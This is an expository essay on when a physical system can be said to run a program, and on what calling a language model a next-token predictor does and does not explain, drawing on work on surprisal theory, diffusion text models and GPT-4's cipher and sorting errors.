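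A measure of simplicity might help distinguish a chip running a program from a rock that has only been labelled as running one. A chip designer can state in one line which voltages count as 1, and the rule covers voltages the chip has never had. The labels for the rock are a list that grows with every minute of the run. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, welcomes Tyler Millhouse's proposal to compare mappings by their algorithmic simplicity. This would rank mappings as better or worse without a sharp line between them. The lack of a sharp line is awkward for a theory on which running a program makes something a mind, but it need not be a problem for an engineer.

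### Mechanisms for computing

On Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, as Shagrir describes it, a system computes only if computing is its function and it is medium-independent, meaning that other materials could do the same job. Piccinini has characterised digital computing as producing strings of digits from other strings of digits by a general rule. A rock has no function, so it does not compute, however well its states match a program. A stomach has a function, but it isn't medium-independent, because digestion depends on particular chemicals and a silicon machine that went through the same pattern would not digest food.

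This account needs a theory of what gives a system its function. A calculator has a function because somebody designed it, but it is less obvious what gives one to a brain or a trained network. Shagrir doubts that function distinguishes computing systems from others. Schweizer thinks Piccinini took what we want from a good explanation of a device and wrongly made it part of the definition of computing. Knowing a system's function also does little by itself to show which of several rival programs it runs. A calculator is for arithmetic whether it carries the one or looks up the answer, and we can only find out which it does by studying its parts.

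With Neal Anderson, Piccinini has also defended a robust mapping account. *Physical Computing* (2022) describes such accounts as requiring an equivalence between the physical and the computational that a simple mapping does not provide. The rock would presumably fail this requirement, because its later states have no labels until someone consults the automaton. In a chip, once engineers have fixed the voltage ranges, a memory cell's voltage determines whether it holds a 1.

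A physical system that closely fits one program can also closely fit another. Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* gives the example of a circuit that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the circuit computes AND, since the output is true only when both inputs are. If 5 volts means "false", the same circuit computes OR. Both descriptions are simple and reliable, and they hold for every input.

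### What the states stand for

Shagrir would settle such cases by asking what the voltages represent. On his semantic view, a computing system runs some formal procedure, its states represent things, and relations among the states mirror relations among the things represented. He has studied the brain circuit that controls eye position, which receives signals that encode the eye's velocity and produces signals that encode its position. Position is the integral of velocity, and the output signals are related to the input signals in the same way. On this view, a rock does not compute because its states don't represent anything.

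Schweizer asks *how* the brain's eye circuit integrates. The account of the circuit gives the inputs, the outputs and the function that connects them, but no intermediate steps. It therefore falls short of even the simple mapping account, which requires a sequence of program states to match. We can know what a system's signals represent, and so which problem it solves, without knowing the procedure it uses.

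Searle's point about observers applies to representation too. If people have to supply the interpretation, computing cannot help explain minds. Shagrir replies that there is little evidence that scientists use computation to explain the mind in wholly non-mental terms. This answer may satisfy someone interested in scientific practice, but anyone who accepts it gives up the hope of such an explanation, which attracted many people to the theory.

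Rescorla thinks content matters for some programs and not others. Suppose an architect orders a lift for a two-storey building, specified by a table of states such as "door closed, first floor". The engineer delivers a box that never moves but has the right buttons, a working door, and a red light that switches on or off whenever the lift should change floors. The box's states match the table one for one, but it does not run the program, because running it requires moving to the second floor. Most people would agree that a lift's states represent nothing, so the box does not fail for lack of content.

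Other programs do mention numbers. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor includes dividing one number by another and keeping the remainder. Rescorla imagines two physically identical machines, one in a society that uses base ten and the other in a society that uses base thirteen. Each machine receives the numerals "115" and "20" and writes "15". This is the correct remainder in base ten. In base thirteen, the numerals stand for 187 and 26, so the remainder should be 5, but "15" stands for 18. According to Rescorla, only the base-ten machine follows Euclid's instructions.

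Given the same input, both machines would always write the same numerals, so the difference in content cannot explain a difference in output, though it does explain why one society gets right answers and the other doesn't. Rescorla concedes that content doesn't help with programs whose states are defined only by their place in the table, and for these he relies instead on conditions like those of Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith.

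### Keeping the loose standard

Curtis-Trudel accepts that everything runs every program but denies that this makes it trivial to say that an object runs a program. He draws on Gottlob Frege's point that a pile of playing cards has no number until we say what to count, since it is both one pack and fifty-two cards. Counting is still informative, because someone who asks how many cards there are has already said what to count. Curtis-Trudel argues that an object likewise runs a program only relative to a labelling scheme, which is a rule that groups the object's physical states and labels each group, and that the context of an inquiry determines which schemes are relevant.

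Suppose a robot is about to cross a room full of obstacles. If we can choose how to label its physical states afterwards, some path-finding program will fit whatever route it takes, so naming that program explains nothing. If we fix the labels beforehand and claim that the robot runs a particular program, we should expect a particular route, and the robot may take another. Engineers choose labels for reasons that do not depend on any one run. They build chips with two stable voltage ranges because such chips are reliable and useful. Neuroscientists group brain states partly by the brain's known anatomy.

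Curtis-Trudel goes too far in extending this to the rock. He says that, given the labels A and B, we can accurately predict that the rock will be in A in the next interval if it is in B now. But the labels cover only states from those seven minutes, and we assigned them by looking at what the rock did, so keeping them fixed doesn't help explain that run. The robot example works because its labels meet a condition we can call independent grounding: we fix the free parts of a description using evidence other than the behaviour it is meant to explain. Neural networks raise the same problem as the rock, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) finds that every neural network implements every algorithm if nothing limits the translation between them.

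Independent grounding also has limits. Curtis-Trudel doubts that any informative general rule exists for choosing labels, and expects researchers sometimes to settle for a scheme because it is convenient. Two laboratories using different schemes might misunderstand each other. He compares choosing a scheme to fitting a curve to data, where scientists also have to balance simplicity against accuracy. In both cases, the real test is whether the description correctly predicts what happens in a situation that wasn't used to choose it.

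Schweizer also keeps the simple mapping account, but denies that running the right program is enough for having a mind. Biologists have no neat sufficient condition for being a brain, and he thinks it would be odd if computation provided one for being a mind. He answers "Yes, and so what?" to the objection that a bucket of water also runs the brain's program.

Schweizer argues that a program explains something only as part of a project that begins with behaviour in need of explanation. The bucket does not talk, so there is no speech for a program to explain. A program that explains a drinks machine must have real coins as its inputs and real cans as its outputs, and the states in between must follow the actual causal path from coin to can. A program for the brain would have to predict both what a person says next and which brain state comes next.

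Other philosophers put much the same demands into the definition of running a program. Whether these demands belong in that definition matters a great deal for a theory that identifies having a mind with running a program. It matters much less for explaining why a machine gave a certain answer, because on either view a bare mapping is not an explanation. Chalmers and Schweizer still disagree about whether there is an objective fact about which programs an object runs. Chalmers says there is, while Schweizer says that we adopt a computational description because it is useful and that its fit is a matter of degree.

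None of these positions has won general acceptance, but each supplies a question for anyone who says that a system runs a particular program.

| Remedy | Question to ask of the claim |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual requirement | Would the system have followed the program from other states and on other inputs? |
| States with separate parts | Does each part of the program's state have its own physical counterpart, which affects the others as the program prescribes? |
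| Natural states | Do the physical states that share a label have anything else in common? |
| Mechanism with a function | Which parts of the system have the job of carrying out these steps? |
| Robust mapping | Could someone tell from the physical state alone which program state the system is in? |
| Representational content | Would the claim become false if the states stood for something else? |
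| Fixed context | What settled the labels, apart from the behaviour they are meant to explain? |
| Loose mapping, with the explanation elsewhere | What can we predict with this program that we could not predict from the inputs and outputs alone? |

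## Why every source of text can be described as a next-token predictor

A chatbot, a novelist and a program that proves theorems all produce text, and each has some probability of producing any given token next. The chain rule of probability guarantees this for any source of text, whatever process produces the words.

### The chain rule

Suppose a source writes texts of two letters, and each letter is a token. It writes "ab" with probability 0.3, "ac" with probability 0.3 and "ba" with probability 0.4. The source may choose each text as a whole, and nothing in these three numbers refers to a next token. But two of the texts begin with "a", so the probability that the first token is "a" is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Half of that 0.6 belongs to "ab", which gives us the probability of "b" after "a":

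$$P(\text{b} \mid \text{a}) = \frac{P(\text{ab})}{P(\text{a comes first})} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

The same division gives the rest of the source's next-token probabilities.

| Text so far | Next token "a" | Next token "b" | Next token "c" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If we draw tokens from this table one at a time, we get "ab" with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, "ac" with the same probability, and "ba" with probability 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. These are the probabilities we started with. Someone who sees only the finished texts can't tell whether the writer chose them whole or token by token.

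For longer texts, *Large Language Models* (2026) derives the rule by repeating one step. The probability of a text is the probability of everything but its last token, times the probability of the last token given the rest. Applying this to the shortened text, and again until nothing is left, gives

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

If the texts differ in length, we also need a special token that marks the end. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves the general result that we can rewrite any probability distribution over finite texts as a set of next-symbol probabilities. The distribution leaves these probabilities undetermined only after beginnings that the source never produces. Our source never starts with "c", so we can put any probabilities in the table for what follows "c".

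The source could also be a person. Suppose a novelist is about to write an opening sentence, and each possible sentence has some probability of being written. Adding the probabilities of all the sentences that start with "It" gives the probability that "It" is the first word. Dividing the probability that the sentence starts with "It was" by that number gives the probability of "was" after "It". The novelist doesn't need to know any of these probabilities and may have thought of the last word first. A theorem prover that always prints the same proof is an even simpler case, because each token has probability 1 given the tokens before it.

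Some readers may doubt that there are definite chances for what a person will write. If they are right, the description doesn't apply to the novelist, though for a reason unrelated to thought or understanding, and it still applies to the theorem prover. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) gives another example by turning a suitable text compressor into an efficient next-token predictor. Decompressing random codes gives each possible beginning of a text some probability. The method divides the probability of one beginning by that of a shorter one, as we did with 0.3 and 0.6.

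Defenders of language models sometimes appeal to this result when a critic says that a next-token predictor can't plan. They reply that a sufficiently powerful one could match any distribution over texts, including the texts of a careful planner. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the "chain-rule-of-probability defense" and object that it concerns only what some next-token predictor could express, not what a network will learn. The defense does answer a critic whose only reason is that the model predicts tokens. But the chain rule applies equally to a program that prints random letters, so it is no evidence that any particular model plans.

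### Text in another order

Some language models, such as the text diffusion model DiffusionGemma, don't write from left to right. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block until it settles into readable text. This takes about twelve rounds on average, according to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). Each possible finished text still has some probability of being produced, and that is enough to describe the model as a next-token predictor using the chain rule.

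For a related type of model, we can compute the probabilities exactly. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in, and a rule decides which blank comes next, for example the one where the network is most confident. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the probability of a given text by replaying this process. Each step puts in the text's actual token instead of a sampled one, and the probabilities that the network gave to those tokens are multiplied together. Adding up the results for all texts with the same beginning then gives next-token probabilities, though for long texts the sum is too large to compute. With a different rule for choosing blanks, the same network gives a different distribution over texts, so its next-token probabilities are defined only in combination with a rule.

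*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) treats left-to-right order as one of many ways to split up the probability of a text. We can describe our two-letter source just as well backwards. Its last letter is "b" with probability 0.3, "c" with probability 0.3 and "a" with probability 0.4, and in each case the last letter determines the first. We could therefore call the source a *previous*-token predictor, and we could describe a chatbot the same way.

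The chain rule puts no limit on how hard these probabilities are to use. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) discusses texts that consist of a number followed by its prime factors. A program that can insert text anywhere can write down some primes, multiply them and put the product in front. A program that has to write the number first, and has no private memory, must then work out the factors from the number, which it can do efficiently only if factoring is easy. These texts have next-token probabilities whatever system wrote them, but the claim that a particular system can write them efficiently from left to right is substantive and might well be false.

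### Two ways to add

Two programs can add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99 in different ways. One looks up the answer in a table with 10,000 entries, and the other works it out by carrying. After "27 + 15 =", both give "42" a probability of 1. They also agree on the other 9,999 sums, so their next-token probabilities are identical. Saying that a program predicts the next token means only that it has such probabilities. In this case, we could know all of them and still not know which program we had.

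A sum outside the table's range can show which program a system is using. Given "127 + 15 =", the carrying program repeats its procedure for one more column and writes "142". The table has no entry for 127, so the program that uses it might print an error or give the answer to the nearest sum it has. A system that writes "142" isn't using that table.

The system could still be using a bigger lookup table, but a table for every pair of numbers of up to n digits needs 10²ⁿ entries. For 30-digit numbers that is 10⁶⁰, far more than there are atoms in the Earth, so a system that succeeds on long sums is very unlikely to be using a complete table. Its success doesn't show that it carries from right to left as children learn to do, since there are other general methods of addition.

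In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote a procedure for addition directly into a language model's weights in each of ten separate sessions. For numbers longer than 12 digits, the agent couldn't run the model and saw only a score for each length. In nine sessions, every check it requested showed 100% at all lengths. In the other, a check showed 14% at 20 digits and 0% at 24, and the agent revised its work. The paper notes that "a correct algorithm extrapolates by construction", so the longer sums tested whether the agent had understood the model it was writing into.

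Even these procedures detect carries only within a limited window of columns. A column whose digits add up to 9 passes on any carry that reaches it, so the model can miss a carry that starts outside the window and travels through a long run of such columns. A run of five to eight is enough, depending on the session. In random sums, about one column in ten adds up to 9, so a run of eight starting at a given column turns up about once in a hundred million times. Random testing would almost never find this flaw, but someone who knows the algorithm can write a sum that exposes it.

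*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) shows that networks that all predict tokens can differ greatly in ability depending on how they are trained. Some networks learned long addition from demonstrations with five-digit numbers, in which each step was written out and the network could use an external memory. They then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Networks trained without the written steps, or without the memory, could handle little or nothing beyond the lengths in their training.

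### A language model for any reader

Next-token probabilities also appear in a theory about human readers. According to surprisal theory, a word takes more effort to read when it is less predictable in its context. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the theory holds that difficulty rises in a straight line with it:

$$d(u \mid c) = -a \log q(u \mid c) + b(c)$$

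Here d is the difficulty of the word u in the context c, q is a language model, a is a positive constant, and b is a baseline that may depend on the context. Researchers estimate difficulty from reading times, eye movements or brain activity.

The theory doesn't specify which language model q is. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, proves that for any pattern of difficulty whatsoever, under mild conditions, some language model fits it perfectly. The proof constructs the model from the difficulties themselves:

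$$q_d(u \mid c) = \frac{e^{-d(u \mid c)}}{Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_{u'} e^{-d(u' \mid c)}$$

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that each word's surprisal is its difficulty plus log Z, and log Z is the same for every word that could follow the context. The theory's equation then holds with a = 1 and b = −log Z.

Suppose that only three words can follow "The old man", and that readers find them increasingly difficult.

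| Next word | Difficulty | Probability in the constructed model | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| who | 2 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| the | 3 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

Each word's surprisal is 0.59 less than its difficulty, so the fit is perfect. The word "the" is difficult because it forces the reader to take "man" as a verb, as in "The old man the boats". If readers had found it the easiest of the three words, we would have given it a probability of 0.67, and the theory would have fitted just as well.

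A model built this way might put some of its probability on texts that never end. Cotterell shows that this can't happen if the difficulty of finishing a sentence has an upper limit. This condition is realistic, because although readers slow down at the end of a sentence, the delay doesn't seem to grow with the sentence's length.

The construction sets the baseline separately for each context, which gives it more freedom than the control variables researchers use, such as word length and frequency. A stricter baseline wouldn't help a defender of surprisal theory much, because a typical reading experiment measures only the word that came next in each context. We could use one constant baseline for the whole experiment, give each measured word the probability that matches its reading time, and spread the remaining probability over the words that nobody measured.

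Cotterell compares the theory to the slogan "survival of the fittest". If fitness is just reproductive success, the slogan means that those who reproduce most reproduce most. Philosophers of biology answered this in the 1970s by treating fitness as a propensity, a tendency to survive and reproduce that depends on an organism's body and behaviour in its environment. Biologists can study body and behaviour without counting offspring, so the claim that fitter organisms will leave more descendants is a prediction that could fail.

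Surprisal theory used to have something similar, the rarely stated assumption that the right language model was the one that best matched the text people produce. Researchers can estimate such a model without measuring reading times, and the assumption implies that better models of text should predict reading times better. Early results fit this prediction. Then in 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that as transformers grow, their surprisal predicts reading times better up to a point and then worse, even though the models keep improving as models of text. Later studies found the same decline in four families of models and in brain imaging, and another argued that leaked test material was not the cause.

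This evidence counts against the assumption but doesn't quite refute it. Cotterell notes that the middle layers of large models may still match human reading well, and that a model of conversation might do better than a model of web text. But the evidence could count against the theory only because researchers had chosen the language model without using the reading times. If they now choose whichever model fits those times, the conflict disappears, but the theory no longer predicts them. Ryo Yoshida and colleagues have come close to doing this by training models on reading times for misleading sentences like "The old man the boats". The models' surprisal then reproduced difficulties that ordinary models underestimate. They still missed some effects of human memory, which suggests that in practice the method can't yet fit everything.

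Cotterell's remedy is to ground the language model independently, by deriving it from facts about the reader, such as the limits of working memory, that researchers have established without using reading times. The labels for a path-finding robot were informative because they met the same condition. In one early attempt, researchers worked out which words a reader with limited memory should forget, and three experiments on nested clauses confirmed the resulting predictions. The grounding was only partial because the underlying language model was GPT-2, which was not chosen for its resemblance to a human reader.

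Fitting a theory to awkward data is sometimes justified. Newton's F = ma would also be empty if we could choose the force after measuring the acceleration, but it has content because separate laws, such as gravitation, specify the force. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers inferred another planet, calculated its position, and found Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, turned out not to exist. Cotterell thinks recent work on surprisal looks more like the search for Vulcan than the search for Neptune.

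### Why this is not the rock's problem

Cotterell's theorem closely resembles Putnam's argument. Putnam chose labels for the rock after seeing what it did, and in the theorem's construction, the language model is chosen after seeing what readers did. In each case, fixing the labels or the model beforehand would restore the claim's content.

We don't have to choose an interpretation to make "it predicts tokens" true of a language model. Putnam's rock runs a program only under a very loose standard, whereas a chip running a language model implements next-token prediction on every account of implementation. Given other prompts, the chip would have produced other probabilities. Engineers built the system for this job and settled which voltages count as 1 before anyone typed a question, and its outputs stand for tokens. The rock meets none of these conditions. But knowing that the chip predicts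 tokens still doesn't let us determine whether it adds by carrying digits or by looking up stored answers.

On the loose standard, a rock can be described as running every program, while the description "it predicts tokens" fits every program that writes text. Stricter accounts of implementation rule out false claims that an object runs a program, but they can't make a true claim more specific. Saying that a calculator turns key presses into digits is likewise undisputed and true on any account, but too general. To learn how a calculator or a language model adds, we need a narrower description of what it does.

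"It predicts tokens" can also have a narrower meaning, that a system computes next-token probabilities at every step of a sampling loop. This is true of a chatbot but false of the novelist, whose next-token probabilities exist only because the chain rule lets us calculate them. It is also false of DiffusionGemma when it refines a block. How much the narrower description explains depends on what such a procedure prevents a system from doing.

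### What writing from left to right rules out

A network that generates text from left to right does a limited amount of computation for each token, can't use text it hasn't generated yet, and can't change a token it has already produced. All three limits matter in a Google DeepMind example, where the prompt is to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4, the left-to-right model from which Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma, answered −1, then worked through the steps, arrived at −25, and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but changed it to −15 and then to −25 as it developed the reasoning later in the same block. Both models had their usual thinking mode switched off.

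The left-to-right procedure helps to explain Gemma's mistake. The model had to give an answer before it had written any steps to work from, and it couldn't go back and change it. If this explanation is right, the model should do better when it writes the steps first.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) considers very simple predictors, in which the next-token probability is a linear function of the text so far. Even these can compute anything a Turing machine can if they may write enough intermediate tokens first. The limit on computation therefore applies to each token and not to the whole text, so a model that can't solve a problem in one step may still be able to solve it by taking more steps.

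Addition also shows the effect of having no access to later text. When people write a sum in the normal order, the first digit of the answer may depend on a carry that begins in the last column. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) tested models on sums with long chains of carries, after the models had started with numbers of up to ten digits and then trained on their own answers to longer sums. Models that worked in reverse, with the units first, remained almost perfect even when a carry passed through 20 columns, while those that used the normal order fell to 80%. A model that ignored the columns to its right would do far worse than 80%. All of the digits being added are in the prompt, so the network can work out a carry before it writes the digit that depends on it. A model can't read its future text, but it may still compute something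 about that text in advance. Evidence about planning inside models bears on how far ahead this goes.

Critics often argue that mistakes must pile up because the model can't take them back. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that this calculation assumes a model that is nearly always right at each step, so other software could check its output and backtrack from errors. The calculation also assumes that only one exact sequence of tokens is acceptable. Gemma's reply about the arithmetic contained an error that it couldn't delete, but still ended with the right number.

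A model can predict one step at a time and still revise its text. The model in *Reviser* (2026) predicts its next action, which may be to move a cursor or insert text. It chooses each action based on all its earlier ones, just as a chatbot chooses tokens, but it can go back and add to the middle of a sentence. A model can also be unable to revise even though it doesn't write from left to right. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, a masked diffusion model can't change a word once it has filled in the blank. DiffusionGemma can, but only until it finishes the current block of 256 tokens.

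So far, models with more freedom to revise their text haven't reasoned better. On the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, DiffusionGemma scored 69.1% when it refined blocks of text and 84.2% when it generated text from left to right with the same weights. The original Gemma 4 scored 88.3%. Google DeepMind attributes the gap between DiffusionGemma and the original to a short conversion and to training that favoured speed, so these scores don't show that left-to-right writing is better for mathematics. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a system can't reason because it has to write one token after another. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) observes that left-to-right models have reached the best results even though they have to commit to decisions in sequence.

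## When the training objective does explain behaviour

Generating text from left to right limits what a model can do as it writes. Its training can explain other behaviour, and this is where the phrase "merely predicts tokens" is most informative. The statistics of the internet text used to fit a network's weights may affect whatever the network does later, even in tasks like decoding a cipher, where probability shouldn't matter.

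*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into predictions and tested them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. (Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it.) The method comes from biology. Clark's nutcracker is a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, so we would expect it to have a good memory for places. It does beat the scrub jay, a relative that depends less on stored seeds, in tests of spatial memory. The researchers asked what we should expect, by the same reasoning, of a system whose main problem has been predicting text.

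### Ciphers and shuffled sentences

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?", and the reader decodes it by moving each letter back. Each coded message has only one right answer, and a program that follows this rule does equally well whatever the message is. McCoy and colleagues predicted that a language model would do better when the message was a likely piece of English.

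Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises the right-hand side of

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor measures how well the coded text fits a proposed message, and the second measures how common that message is in general. For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every wrong message, so the second makes no difference. But a network has learned the cipher only approximately. Suppose a word in the message is "chanted", and the network assigns the coded letters ten times as much probability if the word is "chanted" as if it is "changed". If "changed" is a hundred times as common in that kind of sentence, the combined odds are ten to one for "changed", so the network gets the word wrong.

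These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake, in a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons". McCoy and colleagues analyse the problem the network is trained to solve, without claiming that it performs the calculation. Ku and colleagues use the study as an example of work at Marr's computational level.

To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers started with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less likely set by replacing some words with others that fit the grammar but not the context, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words in those sentences to make a very unlikely set. In one task, which was to join the first letters of seven words, the answer was instead a single word, either common or rare. GPT-4 was less accurate on every task when the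 answer was unlikely.

| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

Tokenization, which often obscures the letters inside a word, probably doesn't explain the trouble with ciphers, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of words correctly in a separate test.

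The researchers also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. In C4, a public collection of web text, the most common cipher shifts are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A model using a general rule for shifting letters would be unlikely to succeed with shifts of 1 and 3 but fail with 2.

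Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in the C4 text corpus as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of lists correctly into alphabetical order but 32% into reverse order. A general difficulty with backward orders does not seem to explain this gap. With lists of numbers, GPT-4 scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, and the corpus mentions those two orders about equally often.

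The analysis also predicts some of the wrong answers. If a network has learned little about a cipher, the coded text gives it little evidence for one message over another, so the network should produce common text. When GPT-4 was given a message about a professor who had founded a newspaper, encoded with a shift of 10, it replied with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

### Where the probabilities came from

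These predictions could have failed, because the researchers estimated the probabilities without looking at GPT-4's errors. They used GPT-2 to score the sentences and counted how often the shifts and sorting orders appeared in C4. If they had called an answer likely whenever GPT-4 got it right, no result could have counted against their predictions. Cotterell found the same problem with surprisal theory when the choice of language model has no independent basis. The results also favour an explanation based on probability over the hypothesis that GPT-4 applied a single reliable rule to every cipher, because under that hypothesis its accuracy should not have depended on the message or the shift.

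One result fits less well. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents. That could be true, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and only someone with access to the training data could check it.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the published version, adds three models from other companies. One of these, Claude 3, decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had a more general method than GPT-4, although its accuracy still jumped at the familiar shift of 13. Both models were trained to predict text. That objective helped to predict where their errors would fall, but it did not determine how general a method each model would learn.

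It is also doubtful that *next-token* prediction in particular explains the errors. McCoy and colleagues accept that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how likely a sentence is, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. DiffusionGemma doesn't write from left to right, but by this reasoning it should also do worse on unlikely messages. "It learned from the statistics of text" would explain the results as well as "it predicts the next token", and it covers more systems.

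The evidence from C4 is a correlation, because nobody controlled how often each cipher appeared in GPT-4's training data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) controlled frequency by adding an artificial task to pretraining text at chosen rates, then training models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights. The larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not. So frequency matters, but how many examples a model needs depends on its size, and a test that revealed GPT-4's weakness on rare tasks may be too easy for a larger successor.

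### Models that train on reasoning

Post-training did not remove these effects from o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 after training it by reinforcement learning to work through problems in a hidden chain of steps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it a selection of the same tasks. Its accuracy on the cipher with a shift of 13 ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

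The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. GPT-4 had scored 3% at joining the *second* letters of a list of words, while o1 scored 99.9%. Scores that high can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the messages were less likely, it was again better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12.

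OpenAI also disclosed how many tokens o1 used in its hidden steps. The model used more of them for unlikely answers on all four tasks that varied the answer's probability. It also used far more for the rarer cipher and for second-letter acronyms than for the common versions of those tasks, even though its accuracy was almost the same. On the three other pairs of tasks, it used almost the same number of tokens for both versions.

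McCoy and colleagues count both the improvement and the remaining gaps in favour of their approach. They attribute the improvement to o1's reasoning training and the gaps to its training on text. Having two causes makes it easy to explain a wide range of results, but their account still ruled some out. It would have counted against the account if o1 had done better on unlikely messages, and the harder sorting task could easily have shown no gap.

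Nobody appears to have rerun these tasks on models from 2025 or 2026 and published the results, so the scores describe systems that companies have since replaced. More recent studies have looked for the influence of familiar text in other ways. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) rewrote 97 famous puzzles to make their answers obvious, and every model did much better on the originals than on the easy versions. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that eleven leading models solved well-known puzzles almost perfectly but often gave the memorised solution when the puzzle had been changed. Training on reasoning doesn't always help. In an example from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) about a pair of permanently infertile rabbits, a model without reasoning training correctly answered that the population stays the same, while a reasoning model treated the infertility as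 temporary and gave the Fibonacci sequence, which is the solution to the famous version.

These puzzles show that familiar text can mislead a model, but they don't measure how familiar it is. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) does, using programming languages that hardly anyone writes. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 684,596 projects are labelled Python, 2,028 Brainfuck, and 11 Shakespeare, a language in which programs look like plays. Models solve nearly all of the benchmark's problems in Python or JavaScript, so the difficulty comes from the language, not the problems. But rare languages may also be awkward. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and its rarity is harder to separate from its awkwardness than it is for shifts of 12 and 13.

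Tools can also reduce the effect. According to *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), coding agents cope with unfamiliar languages by writing programs that generate other programs. McCoy and colleagues had noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it could run code.

The same method might explain some false statements by models. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) considers a model that has to choose between two candidates. The paper counts how often each candidate appears in the pretraining text, and how often it appears together with the task. If the text favours one candidate and the prompt favours the other, the paper predicts that the model will be biased towards the one that appeared more often in pretraining. As with the ciphers, the counts are available before anyone sees the error.

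### Arguments from a model's causal history

Most people who say that a model only predicts tokens want to show that it doesn't reason or has no beliefs, not to predict its spelling mistakes or its trouble with ciphers. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine arguments for this based on a model's causal history, which includes both its training and the process that produces its outputs. Some proponents argue that a mental explanation is superfluous because the causal history already explains the behaviour. Others argue that the history rules out a mental explanation because a mind would need a different causal history.

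A plainer explanation makes a mental one superfluous only if it is better and the two compete, so that accepting the plainer one means rejecting the mental one.

The first condition is hard to meet. We can explain why someone reached for a glass by describing the firing of neurons or by saying that the person was thirsty, and most people accept both explanations. Some philosophers think the two explanations compete, because the neurons seem to be enough to cause the movement. But if that argument counts against language models having minds, it also counts against humans having them.

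A network might learn some logic in order to predict the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Its training on text would then help explain how it came to reason. But the network might have memorised the sentence instead, and we couldn't tell which happened just from knowing that it was trained on next-token prediction.

On the second condition, Grzankowski and colleagues agree that an explanation without mental states is simpler, but simplicity is a reason to prefer it only if the explanations are otherwise equally good. Their example is the Sally-Anne test, in which Sally leaves an object in one place, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the model must predict where Sally will look. If a model passes because it can represent other people's beliefs, it should also pass other tests of that ability. The explanation that it was trained to predict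 text fits success and failure equally well, so people can apply it to any result after the fact.

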